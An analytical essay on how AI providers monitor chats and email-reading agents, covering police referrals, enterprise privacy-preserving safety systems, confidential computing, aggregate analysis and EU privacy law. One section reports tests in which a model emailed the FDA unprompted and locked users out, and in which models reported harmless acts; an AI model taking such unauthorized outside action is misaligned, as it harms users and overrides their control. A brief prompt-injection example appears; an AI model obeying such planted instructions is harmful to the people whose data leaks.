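OpenAI cites a case in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. It told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who, police say, had spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

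The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the lawyer is right, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son because of it. According to Rijo, the lawyer also says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether the conversation was fiction and who first raised the idea of violence. A provider that reports someone should send both sides of the relevant exchange, because police can't judge it from the user's messages alone.

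In Tumbler Ridge the error was the opposite one, not reporting a user who went on to kill, but the June 2025 decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The reviewers had to compare her chats with similar ones that led to nothing. Because killers are rare, most referrals could be mistaken, just as most flags can be. If five of 5,000 equally disturbing accounts belonged to people who would go on to kill, referring them all would give the police five real warnings and 4,995 mistaken ones. The true numbers could be much better or worse. OpenAI has published how many referrals it makes, but not how many conversations its reviewers chose them from.

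O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account to the police today is weak evidence that the original decision was careless, because a company could hardly tell the Canadian government anything else after eight deaths. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

Some of OpenAI's choices look poor even without hindsight. Banning a potentially violent user lets her know that the company has noticed her, without alerting anyone who could help or stop her. OpenAI decided that she was too dangerous for ChatGPT, then failed to notice when she returned. O'Leary also writes that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria "several months" before the letter, so it may have had the looser rules before the attack. Applying them to accounts it had recently banned for violence would have taken modest effort, but O'Leary mentions no such review.

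A lower threshold for reporting is easier to defend if a referral leads to a careful inquiry instead of an immediate arrest. A provider knows what someone wrote but usually not whether he owns a gun, has a history of violence or has already worried his family. Police can often find out, and they need only his name and the relevant messages to do so, not his whole mailbox. But the provider can't control how the police respond, and the same referral could lead to a conversation at the door in one country and an armed raid in another.

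### When the evidence is in somebody's mailbox

OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user depends on what "conversations indicate", which is clear enough for a chatbot. OpenAI says its reviewers consider the interaction, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, but not whether they also consider emails and files that an agent has fetched. Its privacy policies let it monitor such content, so they don't rule this out. OpenAI's safety post about dots has sections on sign-ins, custom rules and checks before an action, but none on referrals. Anthropic is similarly unclear about child abuse material. It says it detects what "users may upload" and doesn't mention attachments that an agent opens.

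The dangerous person may not be the user. Suppose a woman asks her agent to organize her former partner's threats for her lawyer, and the latest one says he will kill her on Friday. That is an imminent risk to a specific person, and it probably meets OpenAI's threshold for reporting better than most chats do. But the provider can't ban the man, because he has no account, and he would have no way to appeal a report. The woman may already have told the police, or she may be afraid of what he will do if they turn up. The provider should normally warn her and ask what she wants. That is harder when the user seems to be planning the attack.

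Someone who emails Martin about explosives to frame him could get his account flagged and, if the provider reported him, could also bring armed police to his home. People already do this with false emergency calls, a crime known as swatting, and an agent that opens every message would give them another way to do it.

Content that an agent retrieves can strengthen the case for reporting a user. Suppose a user tells his agent to order everything on Dan's list, and the agent finds an email from Dan listing the parts for a bomb and the address of a school. Because the user told the agent to act on the email, it is good evidence of the user's own intentions.

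The legal duty to report child abuse material may also apply to what an agent retrieves. If a stranger emails Martin an illegal picture and the provider identifies it when the agent opens it, the provider may have to report it. The provider should say in the report that Martin received the picture and didn't ask for it, or NCMEC and the police could mistake him for the offender.

Investigators could obtain Ruth's letter without a referral from OpenAI. OpenAI defines content data as "text or files input or output" in connection with its services, which could well include a letter that Martin's agent fetched. Police with a warrant for his chats might therefore obtain her diagnosis. OpenAI promises to tell users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or an exception applies, such as an emergency. It makes no such promise to people who wrote to those users, such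 as Ruth. The promise also covers only government demands, so Martin might not learn of a referral that OpenAI made on its own initiative.

### Agents that contact the authorities themselves

An agent with access to email could also report someone without asking its provider or its user. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model, describes tests in which this happened. In one, the model worked for a fictional drug company and had instructions to act boldly in support of its values. When it found evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial data, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. In other tests, it locked users out of computer systems.

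The conditions were unusual. The users were doing something seriously wrong, and the model had powerful tools and a prompt that encouraged it to take the initiative. Anthropic said earlier models had done similar things less readily. It warned that the behavior could misfire if an agent saw incomplete or misleading information. Most mailboxes would give an agent information of that kind.

Later tests supported that warning. In October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models from several companies with Petri, its open-source tool for putting models in simulated situations. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing even when it was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. They seem to have reacted partly to story details like secret memos and complicit managers, and less to whether anyone would get hurt.

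Anthropic and OpenAI now tell their models not to report users to outside parties without authorization. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because its judgment isn't good enough and mistakes would be serious. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, says a model that notices danger should raise it in the conversation and take no outside action without authorization. Neither document measures how often models follow these instructions.

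The instructions are right for personal agents, at least for now. A provider's referral goes through reviewers who can look for an innocent explanation, while an agent could email the police within seconds of reading a forged message. A check like Muse's Sentinel would add some protection by asking the user before the agent sent the email. It would also let a guilty user stop the report, so a provider that wants to catch such users still needs its own reviewers.

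## Can agents be monitored without anyone reading private messages?

A provider can monitor agents without letting its staff read private messages, but software still has to read them, and a person may need to read them when someone disputes a flag. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the two best-known systems of this kind within two weeks of each other, during the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule. Both are for business customers. Other designs use special hardware, run the check on the user's device, or report only patterns across many people.

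### Leaving the records with the customer

Suppose Martin's employer, an engineering firm, uses OpenAI's models with zero data retention (ZDR). On Monday an employee asks about a weakness in some software, and on Thursday about remote access. OpenAI's servers process both requests in readable form, because the model couldn't answer them otherwise. Under Private Safety Processing, the stored copy stays on infrastructure the firm controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

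An AI agent compares the two requests, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). If the agent suspects an attack, the firm gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account, and it may ask the firm for context. OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation even after a flag, but the firm can choose to show it to them.

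The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention, so that a person can review and report them.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic sends the flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business has to turn on each one it wants.

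For its most advanced models, Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment, but these logs aren't encrypted with the customer's own keys. Software turns the text into "anonymized shingles" (short overlapping fragments that make similar documents easy to spot) and looks for patterns of use. Google's contracts with some customers don't give it the right to have people review the logs.

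| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Google Cloud's abuse logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account, if chosen | Customer's environment |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if chosen | Not the customer |
| What checks it | OpenAI's automated system | Anthropic's automated system | Google's automated system |
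| What the provider's staff get | Category and severity | No human review required | No right to review for some customers |
| Who investigates a flag | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer | Not stated |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia compares OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's earlier 30-day rule. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wants to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic's new system moves it much closer to OpenAI's position, and may go further, since the announcement doesn't mention any signal for Anthropic's own staff.

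Sending flags to the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. But if the customer is a company set up to defraud pensioners, the flag warns it that its fraud has been noticed. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to organizations it has approved, though a respectable company can still have a dishonest owner. OpenAI can act against such a customer, but it would have to decide from a label like "fraud, high severity", which could also describe a bank's test of its own customers.

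The customer also takes on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to assign staff to review the alerts. A large bank already has people for this, but a dentist with six employees doesn't, and the alerts provide no protection if nobody reads them.

Neither system was fully in place when its maker announced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that early testers of OpenAI's system included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it has done either. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout and a goal of broad availability in the fall. When Anthropic released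 Fable 5.2 in November, it was still offering temporary zero data retention to eligible businesses, so the system meant to replace it was probably not yet ready for all of them.

### What the customer's keys protect

Customer-held encryption keys make stored copies unreadable to a thief who breaks into the storage or a curious employee of the provider. But the automated system has to decrypt the content to check it, so the text is briefly readable on some computer. The company's software can therefore read data that its employees may be unable to see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, criticizes both companies for not explaining how this works.

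If the bank runs the check on its own servers, it can cut the connection and inspect what the software sends out. If the provider runs it instead, the bank has to trust that nobody has changed the software to save a copy. According to the article, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria for a flag. Gogia thinks the approach is feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that verifying it is the hard part.

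Moving the records doesn't protect them from courts either. ZDR customers' chats stayed out of the New York copyright case because OpenAI had never stored them. Under the new designs, copies of such chats will be stored on the customer's side. Neither company has said whether an opponent in a lawsuit against the AI provider could obtain them.

### Hardware that shuts out its operator

Whoever runs a computer can normally read what is in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data inside protected hardware. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

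The user also needs to know which software is running inside, since a protected machine could run a program that emails everything to the administrator. Remote attestation addresses this by giving an outsider cryptographic proof of which software is running. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open research system for running language models privately, shows how the steps fit together:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
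2. The machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside the protected memory, and the public one goes into a report with the measurement.
3. Verification services tied to the chip makers check evidence from the processor and the graphics chip and sign the report.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value.
5. Only then does the device encrypt the request so that this machine alone can read it.
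6. The machine decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer, and erases the prompt and the model's working memory before sending it.

The prototype runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip with a small model, Llama-3 8B. It adds less than 10% to the time the graphics chip spends on a request, and checking the proof takes only a few milliseconds if the system can reuse a recent one. Those figures exclude any time the protected hardware itself adds. For comparison, the paper cites a system that computes directly on encrypted text, with no trusted hardware, and produces about 0.2 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 300-token email would take 25 minutes.

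*OpenPcc* also compares designs from large companies. Apple has run Private Cloud Compute for consumers since before the paper appeared, and publishes the software images so that researchers can examine them. But Apple makes the chips, runs the service and vouches for both. Google's Private AI Compute has no software available for outsiders to inspect. Anthropic had published only a high-level description of its design. The paper's system separates these roles, so that Intel and Nvidia vouch for the hardware and a different company runs the service. Users still have to trust Intel and Nvidia, though these companies have less reason to want users' mail.

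A provider could use this hardware for misuse monitoring by running its classifier inside the protected machine and letting out only a category and severity. An attested measurement would back its promise that nothing else leaves. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues for using attestation and confidential computing this way, so that safety checks don't depend on routine human access. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, so the company is at least exploring the idea, but its August post on Private Safety Processing doesn't mention either technique.

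*OpenPcc*, however, erases everything about a request before it answers, which conflicts with monitoring behavior over time. As Gogia says, no system can detect such behavior without retaining some information. A monitor that compares Monday's question with Thursday's, for example, must keep some record of Monday's. It could keep encrypted records that only attested software can open, or a short summary instead of the text. Either would be better than a readable log, but both would store data, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

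The protection also doesn't extend beyond the machine. *OpenPcc* doesn't cover attacks such as prompt injection. Even on a highly secure machine, an agent could email Ruth's hospital letter to a stranger if a fake hotel newsletter contained instructions to do so.

### Muse's private machine

Meta plans to give Muse users a version of this protection, called Confidential VM. According to SiliconANGLE, each user's virtual machine would run inside protected hardware, and the user would hold the keys on their own device.

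Mark Zuckerberg's August manifesto, quoted in *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), says people should have a private mode in which no service provider can "see or grant access to your information". If Meta keeps that promise, police who want Martin's mailbox would have to go to Martin or his mail company.

How much privacy this provides depends on how it is built. Muse works while its owner sleeps, so the machine must be able to use the key when his phone is off. In a sound design, the phone would check the attestation and release the key only to approved software. The language model also has to be protected, because Meta could read Ruth's letter if the private machine sent it to an ordinary model server.

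Neither SiliconANGLE nor Fried mentions whether a misuse classifier would run inside the Confidential VM. Without one, Meta would depend on the model's refusals and on limits to what the agent can send out. For example, the Sentinel, the separate agent that approves Muse's actions, could cap emails to strangers without revealing their contents to Meta. If a classifier inside the VM reported to Meta, the machine would no longer be fully private, even with strong encryption and keys held by the user.

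OpenAI competes with Meta on privacy too. Sam Altman said at the launch of dots that OpenAI wanted to set a new standard for privacy in advanced AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in The Verge. OpenAI describes a "protected workspace for each dot" and secure sign-ins. Such a workspace can keep one user's agent away from another user's data, but it does not necessarily prevent OpenAI from accessing that data.

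### Checks on the user's own device

A classifier on Martin's phone could check his request before it was sent, and if the request was harmless, nobody else would learn anything from the check. Google's Scam Detection, for example, already works this way on Pixel phones, using a model on the phone to check for signs of fraud during a call and warn the owner.

Misuse by the phone's owner is harder to check for, because he controls the phone. The fraudster could use a modified app that skips the classifier, or copy the classifier and reword his letter until it passes. The provider could require attestation, in which the phone proves that it is running approved software, but then people with older or modified phones might lose access to the agent.

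A bigger problem for agents is that most of the data never reaches the phone. When Martin's agent searches his mailbox, the mail goes from his mail company's servers to the provider's, and his phone may be switched off. A check on the phone could cover his instructions and approvals, which are the easiest things to justify checking, but it would miss what the agent reads or does overnight.

A device could also remove personal details before sending anything. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. Its weights are public, so developers can run it on their own computers. It could remove Ruth's name from a record that a safety team might later read, but her name would have to stay in the insurance claim because the insurer needs it. Even without her name, the other details in the safety team's record could identify her to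 a relative.

### Patterns without names

A provider may want to know what kinds of misuse are spreading rather than who is responsible. Anthropic built Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, to answer questions like this. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries and drops groups that come from too few people, and a model describes each remaining group. Another check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts then see a heading such as "help with job applications" instead of the conversations.

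Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam meant to fool search engines, though no single conversation looked bad enough to flag. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. A provider could use the same method to check whether its classifiers flag victims of threats, without anyone opening their mailboxes.

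But Anthropic banned the spam accounts, so it must have been able to trace the pattern back to them, which goes beyond aggregate analysis. Clio's privacy also depends on models following instructions to leave out private details, and models sometimes fail to do this. A minimum group size offers less protection than it seems to, because someone who controls many accounts could fill a group with invented conversations that resemble Ruth's, leaving hers as the only real one.

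In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Urania adds random noise to the grouping of conversations and to the counts of keywords, and a model writes descriptions from those keywords without seeing the conversations. In the simplest form of the guarantee, swapping one person's data for someone else's can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

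The same guarantee makes it almost impossible to catch an individual. Suppose a system flags innocent people with probability f. If Martin turns criminal, only his own data changes, so the probability that the system flags him can rise to at most e^ε × f. If f is 0.1% and ε is 1, that limit is 0.27%, so the system would miss more than 99.7% of criminals. To catch 90% of them, ε would have to be at least 6.8, which would let one person's data change their probability of being flagged 900-fold and so provide little privacy.

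Urania's designers built it to study how people use chatbots, so its inability to identify a fraudster isn't a flaw. Better mathematics won't remove this limit, because strong differential privacy prevents the provider from identifying any one user. With aggregate analysis, the provider can learn that bank fraud is increasing and that its classifiers miss a new version of it, but it needs another tool to stop a particular fraudster.

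### Who writes the question?

All the designs that flag individuals limit who sees the content, but the provider still decides what the classifier looks for. OpenAI could add a new category for the classifier to flag even if its staff couldn't read users' mail. Anthropic's announcement gives examples of what its system looks for, all of them serious, but those examples don't prevent Anthropic from adding others.

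A short flag can also reveal a lot. A stranger who sees "Category: self-harm, severity: high" beside a user's name learns something very private about him without reading any of his messages. If the provider can choose the questions, it can learn almost anything from yes-or-no answers, such as whether a mailbox mentions a union or a pregnancy. Twenty answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. So restricting the output to a category protects people only if someone also restricts which categories are allowed and how often the provider can change them.

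Attestation proves that a certain program is running. It could help, but only if it also covers the classifier's instructions and the model itself. A classifier based on a language model may load its instructions from a separate file. If attestation leaves out that file, the provider could change "fraud" to "fraud or a strike" in the instructions, and every user's device would still confirm that the software was unchanged.

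Even then, each software update changes the measurement, and the user's app must accept or reject the new one. If the provider also wrote the app, it will probably accept whatever the provider has signed. A public log of every version makes secret changes harder because outsiders can see that something changed, though they may not be able to tell what. *OpenPcc* notes that researchers can inspect the software Apple runs but can't rebuild it from source code, because Apple has published only part of the code.

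Providers have good reason to keep a classifier's instructions secret, since attackers would use them to find gaps. An outside auditor could read the instructions in confidence and sign the measurement of the version it approved. Users' devices would then refuse to send data to any other version. Waiting for approval would delay urgent changes, such as a rule against a fraud that appeared that morning, so the auditor might let the provider use a new rule for a few days before reviewing it. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and whom to trust with what.

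### When somebody disputes a flag

A reviewer who can't see the content can't correct the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, the classifier produced about 10,000 false flags and 900 correct ones. If OpenAI's staff received only the category and severity of each flag, they couldn't tell which flags were correct. They could punish everyone flagged, ignore them all, or ask for more information.

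OpenAI chose to ask, so a business that wants to appeal can share the relevant conversation from its own records. This would have suited Mark, the father whom Google wrongly accused. But someone who must show private mail or lose an account isn't making a very free choice. The mail that clears a user may also belong to somebody else. If a classifier suspected Martin of forging a medical letter, his best defense would be his correspondence with Ruth, and no appeal process described so far would require anyone to ask her permission.

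Investigating an agent's own failures raises a similar problem. If an agent deletes files in thousands of accounts, engineers need to know what it read beforehand. A company that has given up access to its users' data would have to ask each user for records or try to reproduce the failure with made-up data. Giving up access may still be worthwhile, but it makes some faults harder to fix, including faults that put private data at risk.

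### When the employer is the reader

The business customers who helped design Anthropic's system wanted their own staff to review flags. This makes sense for banks and law firms, whose reviewers may already be cleared to see confidential information that Anthropic's reviewers are not. But the person whose agent raised the flag may prefer a reviewer they don't know, because a stranger at an AI company would probably soon forget Ruth's diagnosis, while Martin's manager might remember it the next time Martin asked for leave.

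The danger is greatest when the employer is the wrongdoer. Suppose an accountant uses the company's agent to collect messages in which her manager tells her to falsify records. A classifier might well flag the file as fraud, and the company would receive the full alert. OpenAI's staff would see only a category, so they wouldn't know that the user was gathering evidence against the people who received the alert.

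Employers may also collect data for purposes other than detecting misuse. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that Meta installed on its US employees' computers to record keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents and said it would not use it in performance reviews. The software could record Gmail. When employees objected, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, suggested not checking personal email at work and said they could not opt out on a work laptop. Following his advice would protect employees' own private information, but it would not protect a friend who writes to an employee's work address.

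An employer can reduce risk without reading more private messages. OpenAI lets administrators on some plans decide which tools and actions each group of employees may use, and agents can ask for permission before they send an email. A company could also send alerts to a small team outside the employee's chain of command and limit each alert to the passage that triggered it. Neither provider requires this in its announcement, although both could make it a condition of using the system.

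### What individual users get

Individual ChatGPT subscribers can't use Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic offers its new system only to organizations. Dots are available to individual subscribers, so a family's mail has weaker protection than a bank's when an agent reads it. OpenAI tells individual users that it encrypts their content in storage and in transit. This protects the content against thieves, but OpenAI holds the keys and can decrypt it. Some business customers can control their own keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

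Among these plans for agents, only Meta's Confidential VM would give individuals their own keys. Fried reported in September that it would be available soon. She also warned that some of Muse's privacy protections don't apply to Meta AI in Facebook or Instagram. Meta may have less reason to want the data because it expects to earn money from Muse through transaction fees instead of targeted advertising.

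The gap is partly due to cost and partly to bargaining power, since a bank can refuse to buy a product and take a large contract elsewhere. But the enterprise designs also rely on the employer, which can store the records, investigate the flag and tell the provider whether the classifier was right. Martin has a consumer account, so no company stands between him and the provider. If the provider sent the flag to him, it would be asking the suspect to investigate himself. If it sent the flag to its own staff with the evidence, they would be reading his mail again.

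In a consumer version, an independent body could review the flags. The provider's software would send it each flag and the few passages that caused it, and the body would tell the provider only whether those passages supported the flag. The reviewers would still be strangers reading private messages, but they would have no commercial use for the messages and no reason to widen the search. For most flags, the provider could avoid human review by choosing a mild automatic response, such as pausing the forty emails and asking the user to confirm each one.

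## What does European privacy law allow?

European law gives AI providers a fairly good basis for checking what users ask their agents to do and what the agents are about to do. The basis for searching the mail an agent has read is much weaker, and no European court appears to have ruled on such searches. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies and public bodies use personal data. The older ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages. Fundamental rights also matter, though they mostly restrict what governments may order companies to do.

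### Who is responsible for what the agent reads?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller must have a legal basis for using the data, inform the people concerned and answer to regulators.

Martin has almost no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts purely personal or household activities such as claiming on travel insurance. The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the tools for those activities, so a consumer agent's provider is probably the controller for much of what the agent does. The provider is almost certainly the controller for misuse monitoring, since it alone decides what counts as misuse and how long to keep the evidence.

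If Martin uses his employer's agent, the employer is normally the controller and the provider its processor. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes this view in its guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). But a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. The AEPD gives security and retraining models as examples. It accepts that such uses can be lawful, but expects the customer to check.

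A contract may call a provider a processor, but regulators and courts look at who actually made the decisions about the data. Anthropic was arguably a controller when it required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days, because it set that rule for its own safety reasons.

### What legal basis can a provider use?

The GDPR has six legal bases for processing personal data, and most of them don't fit misuse monitoring. Consent doesn't work because a fraudster would refuse it and nobody has asked Ruth for hers. A provider can also use data it needs to perform a contract with the person the data is about, but Ruth has no contract with the provider.

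That leaves legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains the conditions for relying on them in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A company must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

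Misuse monitoring easily meets the first condition. The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and the interest can belong to a third party, such as the forty pensioners.

Necessity is harder to show, because the provider has to explain why a less intrusive check wouldn't work about as well. If a cap on emails to strangers would stop most mass fraud, the provider would need a reason to read the user's mailbox too. Anthropic's retreat from its 30-day rule would count against its claim of necessity. If the company answered that banks are less risky customers than anonymous individuals, it would have to prove that.

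The balancing test depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Martin can expect some checks on his requests, but Ruth wrote to her brother and had no reason to expect an AI company to examine her letter for signs that he was a criminal. Safeguards such as short retention and strict limits on access count in the provider's favor.

A provider has less freedom if its purpose is to help the police. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't normally rely on legitimate interests to share data with police for fighting crime, because fighting crime is unrelated to its business. The company needs a legal duty to share the data. However, the GDPR's preamble allows reports of possible crimes in individual cases. OpenAI's referrals about violence are therefore easier to defend than a program that collected mail in case the police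 wanted it later.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires a hosting service to tell the authorities if it comes to suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An AI provider that stores users' chats and files may count as a hosting service, but this is not settled.

### Can a provider add a new target?

The GDPR also requires controllers to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not to reuse it in ways that conflict with those purposes. "Safety" is probably too vague a purpose, since it could cover anything from stopping a bomb plot to protecting the company's reputation. To decide whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, a controller considers the link between the two, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely effects on people and any safeguards.

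This rule is a legal obstacle to the easy edit described earlier, where someone changes a classifier's instruction from "fraud" to "fraud or a strike". The provider would then be using private mail for a purpose unrelated to fraud. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about trade union membership. But the law can't prevent someone from making the edit, and a regulator can act only if it finds out about it.

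Data minimization means using only the data that a purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that must check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list and process everyone's name, or ask the organizer about that one person.

Martin's agent could similarly extract only the date of the operation from the letter, though the insurer may insist on the whole letter. For the misuse check, the provider could record that the agent sent one file to a known insurer. That would be enough for the provider to notice if the same account sent claims to thirty insurers, without anyone reading about Ruth's depression.

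### Health data and suspected crimes

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest, but not legitimate interests. Ruth hasn't consented, and no EU law specifically authorizes AI providers to search health letters for misuse.

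The Meta judgment makes this worse for providers. The Court said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Almost every mailbox contains something about somebody's health, so the prohibition could cover entire mailboxes.

Read literally, this rule would forbid much more than misuse monitoring. The agent also reads Ruth's diagnosis, as does any cloud service that indexes mail for search. Regulators have been looking for a workable middle position. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the EDPB does not treat the incidental collection of sensitive data as automatically unlawful, provided the company has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. A mail provider might make the same argument, but it is weaker for a mailbox. The guidelines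 cover data scraped from the internet, where a company can often choose which websites to avoid, while a mail provider can't know which of Martin's emails mention an illness until something has read them.

Article 10 of the GDPR lets a private company use data about criminal convictions and offenses only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The Court has applied similar rules to reports of criminal proceedings that had not led to a conviction, but it is unclear whether a classifier's output counts. A score of 0.7 for "fraud" may be too uncertain to be data about an offense, while a reviewer's written conclusion that Martin forged a medical letter seems much more likely to qualify. If Article 10 applies, providers would need a specific law to allow some of the records they now keep under their own policies, such as Anthropic's stored classification scores.

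### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Blocking one email probably isn't serious enough, but closing an account that holds years of someone's work could be, because Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) looks at whether a decision has a prolonged effect or significantly changes a person's circumstances.

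A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the user has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or the user's agreement, it must let the user give their side, challenge the decision and have a human review it. The rules are stricter if the decision uses health data.

A provider can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every flag. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had banned for suspected fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A classifier's score may therefore fall under Article 22 even if somebody else closes the account.

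But Article 22 would probably not have helped Mark, the father whom Google wrongly accused, even if he had lived in Europe. The article protects people from decisions made without human judgment, and a person at Google had looked at his photos and wrongly agreed with the classifier. He would have had to rely on other rules, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate.

The GDPR also requires a company to write an impact assessment before it starts using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The AEPD doesn't think every agent needs one, but the GDPR lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so a provider that checks millions of mailboxes for misuse would almost certainly need one. If the risks remained high after its safeguards, the provider would have to consult a regulator before starting. Providers don't have to publish these assessments, so Ruth can't find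 out whether Martin's provider considered people like her.

### What does the provider owe Ruth?

When a company gets one person's data from another, it normally has to tell the first person within a month what data it has, where the data came from and what it is for. Taken strictly, this would require Martin's provider to write to everyone in his mailbox, which would surprise most of them and reveal that he uses an agent.

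Providers can probably rely on an exception that applies when informing each person would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts in its scraping guidelines that this exception may cover people whose data a company collects from the web. The company still has to protect those people in other ways, for instance by publishing the information. A second exception applies if telling someone would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, as it might in a fraud investigation. Under either exception, a provider still has to say something publicly about how a misuse check treats correspondents' mail.

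Ruth could also ask the provider for a copy of her data, object to its use or ask for its deletion. If she objected, the provider would have to stop using the data unless it could show compelling reasons that outweighed her interests. This right is strong in law, but to use it she would first have to find out which company Martin uses. The provider would then have to find her letter among his records, and might have to black out the parts about him before sending her a copy.

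Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns that an agent's logs may contain data about people who should never have been part of the task. It wants agents designed so that companies can answer these people's requests about their data. An index of every name in every mailbox would make those requests easier to answer, but it would be dangerous for a provider to hold.

### Does a message stay confidential after delivery?

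The ePrivacy Directive requires EU countries to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" of communications by anyone other than the users, without "the consent of the users concerned". The usual reading is that everyone in the conversation has to consent, so Martin couldn't consent for Ruth. A provider would need her consent or a law that made an exception, and couldn't rely on legitimate interests instead.

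It is unsettled whether this prohibition covers an AI provider that reads mail after delivery. The best argument that it doesn't is that confidentiality protects a message only in transit. Once Martin has the letter, he can show it to a lawyer, a translator or an agent. The Commission's 2017 proposal for a new ePrivacy law supported this view, since under its preamble the ban on interception applied only until the recipient received the message. But lawmakers never adopted the proposal, and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the text.

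On the other hand, the directive prohibits storage and surveillance as well as tapping, and the prohibition applies to anyone other than the users. Martin let the agent read the letter so that it could file a claim, but he didn't ask the provider to look for crimes in it. If delivery ended all protection, a company could escape the rule by waiting a second before it scanned a message.

The law may therefore treat agents differently depending on how they work. An agent that searches old mail for an insurance policy resembles a secretary going through a filing cabinet. Opening every new message as it arrives, as ChatGPT's standing tasks for Gmail do, is closer to surveillance of a conversation. The case against scanning is also stronger when the agent's provider runs the mail service, as Google does, because the directive was written for communications services.

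In 2006, European regulators accepted that email companies could screen messages for viruses and spam, partly because companies have a duty to keep their services secure. They did not accept searches for other kinds of content without users' consent. By the same reasoning, a filter that scans for hidden instructions to Martin's agent would be much easier to defend than one that scans for evidence against Martin.

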